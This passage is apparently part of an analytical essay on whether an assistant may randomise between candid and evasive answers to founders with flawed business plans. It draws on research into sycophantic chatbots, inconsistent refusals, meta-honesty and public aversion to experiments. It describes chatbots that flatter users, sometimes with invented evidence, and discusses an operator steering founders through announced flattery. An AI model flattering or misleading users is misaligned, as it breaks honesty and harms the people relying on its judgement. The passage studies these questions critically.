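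Even a user who reasons perfectly is only partly protected against a chatbot that sometimes flatters her. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who follows Bayes' rule through 100 rounds of conversation. In each round, she says which of two views she favours and the chatbot reports a piece of evidence. With a set probability, it flatters her by reporting whatever best supports that view, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it reports a randomly chosen true fact. The researchers counted how often she became at least 99% sure of the false view.

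If she assumed that the chatbot was impartial, this happened significantly more often than with a chatbot that really was, even when it flattered her in only 10% of rounds. If she knew that it might flatter her and estimated how often, the risk was much lower, but still higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were flattery. When it flattered her more often than that, she soon noticed and stopped believing it. Some honest replies can therefore make a flattering chatbot more dangerous, because the user keeps believing it.

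Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that could flatter only by choosing among true facts, much as the evasive answer praises a plan's real merits. The informed user found this flattery harder to detect, and her risk kept rising as the share of flattery increased.

### Asking again

A founder who doubts an answer can ask again. If the assistant makes a new draw each time, four attempts give her a 93.75% chance of at least one candid answer. If her plan is bad, one candid answer is enough to reveal it. If her plan is good, she hears praise every time, which never proves that it is good but raises the probability from two-thirds after one answer to four-fifths after two and 16/17 (about 94%) after four.

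Users who ask repeatedly can therefore recover most of the candour lost through randomising. Founders who are sure of their plans have the least reason to ask twice, although some of them need the warning most. Repeated asking also stops the evasive answers from protecting people's feelings, since nearly all founders with flawed plans would hear the blunt verdict if they asked four times.

A confidential fact is even harder to protect, because a single disclosure reveals it. Suppose the assistant from the earlier example, which knows that a team is about to close, tells employees the truth only 10% of the time. The chance that it has revealed the closure is 65% after ten questions and 90% after 22. The questions needn't all come from one person, since colleagues talk to each other.

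### Fixing the draw

The operator can prevent this by making one draw for each user and question and reusing the result. A founder who asks about her forecast again gets the same kind of answer as before. Her question about a lease gets a separate draw, so she isn't stuck with evasive answers on every subject.

The drawback of a fixed draw is that an unlucky founder can no longer get a candid answer about her forecast by asking again. Repeated answers can also give her false confidence. Four rounds of praise are no more informative than one, so the chance that her plan is good stays at two-thirds. If she takes each answer as a fresh judgement, she will estimate it at 94%.

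People seem to treat agreement between answers as confirmation. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability, and Anthropomorphization*, showed each of 19 participants one answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten answers, all to the same question, and measured their trust after each. They found no statistically significant effect on trust scores, which isn't surprising with so few people. But in interviews, one participant said the overlap between the ten answers made the system seem reliable, and another said frequent disagreement would lower their trust. The second participant also thought varied answers showed how much the system knew, so inconsistency doesn't always count against a system.

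The operator also has to decide what counts as the same question. If correcting one figure triggers a new draw, a founder can get a different answer with a trivial change. If it doesn't, a founder who has rewritten her forecast may get the evasive answer again because of the draw made for the old one.

Even a fixed random draw for each user isn't enough to protect a secret, because every additional employee who asks about the closure brings a new draw. The operator would need a single draw for the whole company, which would either keep the secret from everyone or reveal it to anyone who asked. An operator that needs to keep the secret wouldn't take that risk.

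### How often current models change their answers

Current models already answer some questions differently from one run to the next, although nobody designed them to trade off values by randomising. Most measurements of this variation concern refusals, so they don't show how often a model would switch between candour and flattery.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models and sampled 20 responses to each. Another model classed each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the responses were not all in the same class. Most of these requests still had a clear majority, and only 7% to 12% had fewer than 16 of the 20 responses in the same class.

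Some of the variation came from *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At the highest setting tested, 13% to 24% of requests got more than one class of response across five runs. At zero, where the model should always pick the most probable word, 5% to 12% still got more than one. Larsen attributes this partly to small rounding differences in the hardware and partly to inconsistent grading. Responses were least stable for requests for copyrighted text and most stable for requests about self-harm. He suggests that responses vary more where it is less clear what counts as harm.

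For Llama 3.1 8B at the highest temperature, a single response matched the majority class about 90% of the time, so a test that samples each request once will misjudge the model's usual response to some requests. All four models have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may respond more consistently.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including several leading ones from early 2026. In one part, each model received 15 biology requests that any well-aligned model should refuse, five times each. Seven models refused all 75 times, and the other 12 refused between 1 and 72 times. These totals don't directly show whether a model responded differently to the same request. But a model that treated each request the same way all five times would have a total divisible by five, and only one of the 12 does. At least 11 models therefore had inconsistent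 results on some request, although the automatic classifier may have caused some of this by missing politely worded refusals.

Four of the seven consistent models came from Anthropic, and all their refusals came from a separate content filter. An operator may thus find it easier to get consistent refusals from such a filter than from the model itself.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes repeatedly asking models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement. At temperature zero, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs and gave a rating in the other 14. In a later round, it refused in 3 of 20. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on its website, but never when the researchers used the same version through its API, the connection developers use to build their own products.

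Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, found a similar gap on a larger scale. They put 30 suicide-related questions to five models, 100 times through APIs and 100 times through the public apps. The models answered directly 77% of the time through the APIs and 62% through the apps. This shows that an answer can depend on how a person reaches the model, which most users would have no reason to suspect. Because the rates combine many questions, they don't show how often a model changed its answer to any one of them.

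Less research has examined how inconsistency affects users. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports that an assistant's consistency affected several measures of how much people relied on it, but not how many questions they answered correctly. People may therefore react to inconsistency without getting better at telling good answers from bad.

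### Announcing the lottery

An operator could tell founders that the assistant gives frank feedback in half of its conversations and only encouragement in the rest. If half of all plans are good, a founder who understood this would know that a praised plan has a two-thirds chance of being good, so she would have no false belief about the policy.

*Meta-Honesty* (Yudkowsky, 2018) proposes a rule that people who think lying is occasionally justified should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and should answer truthfully when someone asks in what circumstances they would lie. Pace (2019), reviewing the essay, treats this openness as a basis for trust between people who disagree about when lying is justified. Under this rule, an assistant that points out unrealistic forecasts only about half the time would have to say so if a founder asked whether it would tell her about one.

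But Yudkowsky doesn't think being open about the rule removes the deception. Someone who knows the rule won't think of every exception each time she hears an answer, so he calls a lie told under an exception "still deception". His test is whether the speaker would defend the lie to a person who had never heard of the rule. By that test, an operator would have to defend the evasive answer to a founder who never read the notice, just as it would under an honesty rule that applied to every conversation.

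The study by Jones and colleagues also suggests that a notice may not change much. The students had read a general warning, and those who couldn't check the answers still followed the half-right assistant 88% of the time. A notice giving exact odds might work better, but the study didn't test one.

The operator can influence even founders who understand the odds perfectly. Chandra and colleagues compare their result to *Bayesian persuasion*, an economic theory showing that a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even when the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose founders launch whenever their plan is more likely to be good than bad. Under the announced mixture, a praised plan has a two-thirds chance of being good, so founders who hear praise launch. Three-quarters of founders hear praise, although only half have good plans. An operator that sells services to new businesses could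 profit from this without hiding anything.

Disclosure also makes the evasive answer less tactful. Founders who know that one praised plan in three is bad will find praise less comforting, even if their own plan is good. If this doubt lowers the evasive answer's tact score from 10 to 8, the mixture averages 5 for tact, no better than the guarded compromise.

A founder might then ask whether hers is one of the frank conversations. If it isn't, answering "yes" would be a lie and answering "no" would end the evasion. The assistant could decline to say, but it would have to decline in the frank conversations too, because otherwise declining would reveal the answer.

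### Declining every time

An assistant can keep a secret without lying if it declines to answer both when it has something to hide and when it doesn't. Yudkowsky calls this *Glomarization*. His examples are a navy that never says which submarines carry nuclear weapons and a writer who never says whether he wrote a particular anonymous work.

Bayes' rule shows why the assistant has to decline every time. Suppose 10% of teams are due to close, and the assistant always declines to answer their members. The table shows what an employee can infer from a refusal, depending on how often the assistant also declines when no closure is planned.

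| Refusals when no closure is planned | Chance of closure after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| Half the time | 18% |
| Always | 10% |

The last row is the only one in which the refusal reveals nothing. The drawback is that employees whose jobs are safe can't get reassurance from the assistant.

Yudkowsky argues that refusing every question on a subject, whether or not there is anything to hide, works for narrow subjects but not as a general policy. Somebody who wants to be able to hide what he did last night would also have to refuse to say what he did on ordinary nights. Because so many innocent questions might touch on a secret, he could hardly answer anything. People who don't know about his policy would also take a refusal as a sign of guilt. An assistant could decline all questions about staffing plans, since the subject is narrow, provided that employees know it always does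 so. Business plans are too broad for this, because an assistant that never gave a verdict on a forecast would be little use to founders.

An assistant can use a lottery to decide when to decline to give a verdict. If it tosses a coin before reading a founder's plan and openly declines if it lands tails, the missing verdict reveals nothing about the plan. This avoids the deception and preserves the value of praise, but founders with good plans also get no verdict half the time.

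A policy of always declining to reveal a secret also depends on the model following it reliably. If the assistant protects a secret in 99% of conversations and 200 employees ask about it, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them learns it. An operator can avoid that risk by keeping the secret out of the documents the assistant can read.

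## Whether people accept being treated by lot

An operator that announces its lottery needs to know how founders will react. Pearson Education ran a similar lottery with its teaching software, randomly giving schools one of three versions of a program for mathematics and computer science students. Two versions showed encouraging messages while students worked, and the third showed none. The company drew public criticism when the press reported the test, although apparently nobody had complained about the old software, which had no such messages.

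Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) argue in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that people may accept either of two policies for everyone, yet object when somebody randomly divides people between them to learn which works better. Other researchers dispute this. The experiments all concern tests meant to end once the answer is known, so they are only indirect evidence about whether people would accept an AI system that permanently randomises between candid and evasive answers.

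### Objecting to a test of two acceptable policies

Meyer and colleagues first asked 413 people in the United States about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist, because infections from catheters are killing patients. Each participant rated one decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Printing the checklist on every doctor's badge averaged 3.93, and putting it on a poster in every treatment room averaged 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster averaged 2.74.

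The team ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants in all. Participants rated the experiment lower than the policies in six of the seven scenarios unrelated to hospitals, including those about retirement plans and self-driving cars. The exception was basic income. Clinicians at a large US health system reacted much like the general public, so unfamiliarity with medicine doesn't explain the result.

One scenario is closer to a mixture policy than the others. In a walk-in clinic, some doctors prescribe drug A for high blood pressure and others prescribe drug B, and patients see whichever doctor is free. In the scenario's three versions, one of the doctors, Dr Jones, gives all his patients drug A, gives them all drug B, or assigns the drugs at random. Chance affects which drug a patient gets in every version, so a dislike of chance alone shouldn't make the third look worse. Participants still rated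 random assignment lower, though the gap was about 30% smaller than in a similar scenario without the walk-in clinic. A repeat on a different survey platform found a much smaller gap, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants judged Dr Jones's decision, not the clinic's arrangements, so the study doesn't show that they approved of patients getting different drugs by luck.

The researchers also read participants' explanations in four of the studies. Of those who rated an experiment, 24% complained about experimenting on people and 18% about a lack of consent or notice. No more than 6% in any of the four studies complained about randomisation. People don't always know or state their real reasons, but these comments suggest that an operator would face more anger for seeming to experiment on founders than for randomising.

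Some participants read that the hospital director would eventually give all patients whichever version of the checklist saved more lives. Across six experiments, this good purpose made almost no difference to the ratings. An operator that mixes candid and evasive answers indefinitely couldn't even offer that justification.

### When an average misleads

Each participant rated only one decision, so nobody could compare the same person's views of the experiment and of the policies. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, illustrate the problem with the example of a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%. Serving one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody minds the randomising.

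The same could happen with the business plan. Suppose half of founders rate the candid answer 5 and the evasive answer 2, and the other half do the reverse, so both answers average 3.5. If every founder rates a coin toss between the answers 2, the same as the answer she likes less, the coin toss looks much less popular than either answer, even though no founder rates it below both.

Figures from Meyer and colleagues fit this explanation in some scenarios. In the retirement plan scenario, 19.4% of participants objected to each of the two policies and 36.8% objected to the experiment. If no one objected to both policies, 38.8% would object to at least one, so dislike of the policies could account for all the objections to the experiment.

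Dietvorst and colleagues tried to correct for this in the seven scenarios outside hospitals. They asked 99 new participants to rate both policies in each scenario, to measure how closely one person's two ratings tend to agree. They then paired the original ratings to match that level of agreement, as if each pair came from one person, and took the lower rating from each pair. These lower ratings averaged 3.44 and the experiments' ratings averaged 3.48, so the apparent dislike of experiments disappeared. Meyer and colleagues did not accept that their own analysis had a problem or that this one fixed it. They instead described it as an additional exercise that combined new and old data and reached a different conclusion.

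The critics left out the two medical scenarios because they thought the descriptions were unfair to the experiment. Only participants who read about the experiment learned that the hospital director could have used both badges and posters, so he appeared to withhold a possibly life-saving measure from some patients for no reason. In the other scenario, Dr Jones seemed unsure how to treat his patients only in the version where he ran an experiment, and that trial might have been illegal.

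This is a flaw in a survey about experiments, but it is part of what founders would object to in the mixture. When an operator announces that the assistant gives candid answers half the time, every founder learns that it could have given her a candid answer.

### The worst policy in the experiment

Critics of Meyer's team explain objections to experiments differently. *Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) reports six studies in which participants judged either a company's new policies or an experiment that tested them. When participants accepted all the policies, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal results and no consent. When they rejected a policy, they also rejected the experiment containing it, but less strongly than the policy itself.

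In an interview, Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example of a company that wants its employees to exercise. People don't mind if it pays some of them €5 for going to the gym and gives the rest nothing. They do mind if it fines some of them for staying away, but because they dislike the fine itself. He thinks they would object even more if it fined everybody.

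On this account, an operator can predict how people will react to a mixture by asking what founders would think if they all got the evasive answer. If they would find that unacceptable, giving it to half of them is unacceptable too. This resembles the view that an operator may randomise only among behaviours that are acceptable in themselves, although here the standard is public opinion.

The milder reaction to experiments may not carry over to an assistant that randomises its behaviour. People may object less because an experiment exposes fewer employees to a bad policy, and randomising would likewise expose fewer users to bad answers. But Simonsohn also suggests that people tolerate bad treatment more readily when somebody might learn from it, which wouldn't help an operator that already knows the effects of its evasive answers.

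### Asking each person about every option

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) set out to settle the disagreement by having each of 1,955 participants rate both policies and the experiment in one of five scenarios. The experiment always ended with everyone getting the better policy. This design let them compare each person's rating of the experiment with the lower of that person's two policy ratings.

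| Scenario | Least-liked policy, average | Experiment, average | Rated experiment below both policies | Ranked experiment best | Ranked experiment worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 37% | 46% |
| Walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 40% | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 46% | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 42% | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 22% | 42% | 31% |

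In four of the five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. Two of those four, genetic testing and retirement plans, were among the seven scenarios in which the critics' reanalysis had found no such dislike. About a quarter of all participants called the experiment inappropriate but objected to neither policy. The dessert problem can't explain these results, because each person's rating of the experiment is compared only with her own ratings of the policies.

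Because every participant knew about both policies, the design removes another of the critics' complaints, but not the suspicion that a doctor who experiments is incompetent or breaking the law.

Participants were sharply divided about the experiment. In the walk-in clinic, 59% thought it was the best of the three options and 37% thought it was the worst. An operator that looked only at the average rating of 3.47 might expect mild indifference rather than many supporters and many opponents.

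### Later replications

*Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reports seven further studies with 5,200 participants. One repeated an earlier study exactly, and the other six changed the wording, the countries or the recruitment method. Mažar and her two co-authors concluded that there was too little evidence of a general dislike of experiments. According to *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, an article from the co-authors' faculty, Aarhus BSS, only the exact repeat reproduced the original result. The changes included describing decisions in the past tense instead of the present and giving participants more ways to respond.

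Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that these studies changed too many things at once. Participants had to judge several hospitals on six measures each, instead of one doctor on one measure, and may have stopped paying attention. Some measures showed a dislike of experiments while others didn't, and the design can't show which change mattered. Even if this objection is right, a reaction that weakens when researchers reword the question is a poor basis for predicting how founders would respond to an assistant.

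In another set of surveys, *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues questioned 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public between August 2020 and February 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% of participants rated the experiment below both policies, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. Some of the researchers had also worked on the original studies, and the scenarios were similar, so the surveys are not an independent check on those studies.

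Participants disliked experiments on most rules and procedures, such as wearing masks or turning patients on ventilators face down, but showed no significant dislike of experiments on new Covid drugs and vaccines. Vogt and colleagues had suspected that people object to trials partly because they assume experts already know what works, which nobody could reasonably assume about drugs for a new disease. But participants also showed no significant dislike of experiments on school reopening, so uncertainty about drugs can't be the whole explanation.

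### From these surveys to an assistant

Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of policies that people found about equally appropriate. A patient, for example, has little reason to care whether the checklist is on a badge or a poster. The candid and evasive answers differ far more, since only one tells the founder that her business will probably lose money. The surveys are therefore better evidence about whether people accept randomising between the direct and gentle answers, which both mention the problem.

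Participants were also judging an invented decision that didn't affect them. A founder who has lost her savings after an evasive answer may feel differently from somebody filling in a questionnaire. Being affected could also make people object less, because a user who gets a helpful answer may not care how the assistant chose it.

A more direct test would ask each founder to rate five policies for the flawed plan: always candid, always evasive, always guarded, a coin toss for each founder, and alternation in order of arrival. Researchers could then check whether she rated the coin toss below the answer she liked least. If she rated it below alternation, she would be objecting to something about chance itself, since both policies give half of founders each answer. The description would need to avoid the word "experiment". A second group could rate the policies after receiving one of the answers.

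### Weighing chances against outcomes

Even founders who fully understand the coin toss could disagree about it, because some care more about fair chances and others about fair outcomes. A weighted average of the two can represent the views of someone who cares about both.

Suppose she is judging how an assistant treats Ann and Ben, who have the same flawed plan. Let $a$ and $b$ be their candour scores, and suppose she focuses on whichever of them does worse. If $\delta$ is the weight she puts on chances, between 0 and 1, she values a policy at

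$$V = \delta \min\big(\mathbb{E}[a], \mathbb{E}[b]\big) + (1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(a,b)\big].$$

The first part compares what the two can expect before the draw. The second compares what they actually receive, and then averages over the possible draws.

If the assistant tosses a separate coin for each of them, both expect a candour score of 6. After the tosses, there is a one-quarter chance that both have 10. Otherwise at least one of them has 2. The lower score therefore averages $10/4 + 2 \times 3/4 = 4$, and

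$$V = 6\delta + 4(1-\delta) = 4 + 2\delta.$$

The guarded compromise gives both founders 5 for certain, so it is worth 5 whatever $\delta$ is. She prefers the coin toss if $\delta$ is above 1/2 and the compromise if $\delta$ is below 1/2.

Whether she prefers the lottery also depends on how the assistant randomises. If it tosses one coin to decide which of the two gets the candid answer, the other always gets 2 for candour. The lottery is then worth $2 + 4\delta$, and she prefers it only if $\delta$ is above 3/4. If a single toss gives both of them the same answer, they always end up equal and the lottery is worth 6 whatever $\delta$ is. The results for tact are the same, because the two answers have the same scores with candour and tact swapped.

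The calculation treats each value separately. If she instead judges each answer by the value it serves less well, each of these lotteries is worth only 2, and she prefers the compromise no matter how much she cares about fair chances.

Different weights could divide founders as sharply as the walk-in clinic divided participants in Heck and colleagues' survey, but the survey doesn't show that the participants disagreed because of different weights. In the earlier studies of blood-pressure drugs, only 2% to 4% of those who rated an experiment mentioned unequal treatment or a preference for one of the drugs.

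### What approval can establish

If a good survey found that most founders accepted the coin toss, the operator could expect to lose little trust by announcing it. The operator could also say that founders who signed up after reading the announcement had agreed to it. But the survey would not settle whether it is right to withhold a warning from half of them.

Approval can depend on details with no moral importance. If people object to a decision described in the present tense but accept the same decision described in the past tense, at least one of those reactions is a poor guide to whether the decision is right. Participants in *Critical Condition* also accepted experiments that involved deception if they accepted the policies being tested. An operator can't conclude from this that it may deceive its customers whenever the consequences seem harmless.

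People's disapproval of a test doesn't prove that the test is wrong. Meyer and colleagues think people are often mistaken when they prefer an untested policy to a test of two acceptable ones, because the test exposes nobody to anything worse and might reveal which policy is better. When Pearson tested encouraging messages in its software, students who saw none attempted more problems. Without the test, the company might have added the messages for everyone and made its software less effective.

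Public opinion matters to an operator even when it is mistaken, because people who feel tricked may stop using the assistant. Meyer and colleagues worry that organisations expecting objections will run their tests in secret. An operator that hid its lottery would avoid immediate complaints, but it could no longer claim that founders had consented.

Even if 80% of founders accept the coin toss, they also can't consent for the other 20%, who have not agreed to risk missing a warning. Consent would be most convincing if every founder could choose between the lottery and a candid answer, but an operator that offered this choice could give the candid answer to everyone who asked for it.
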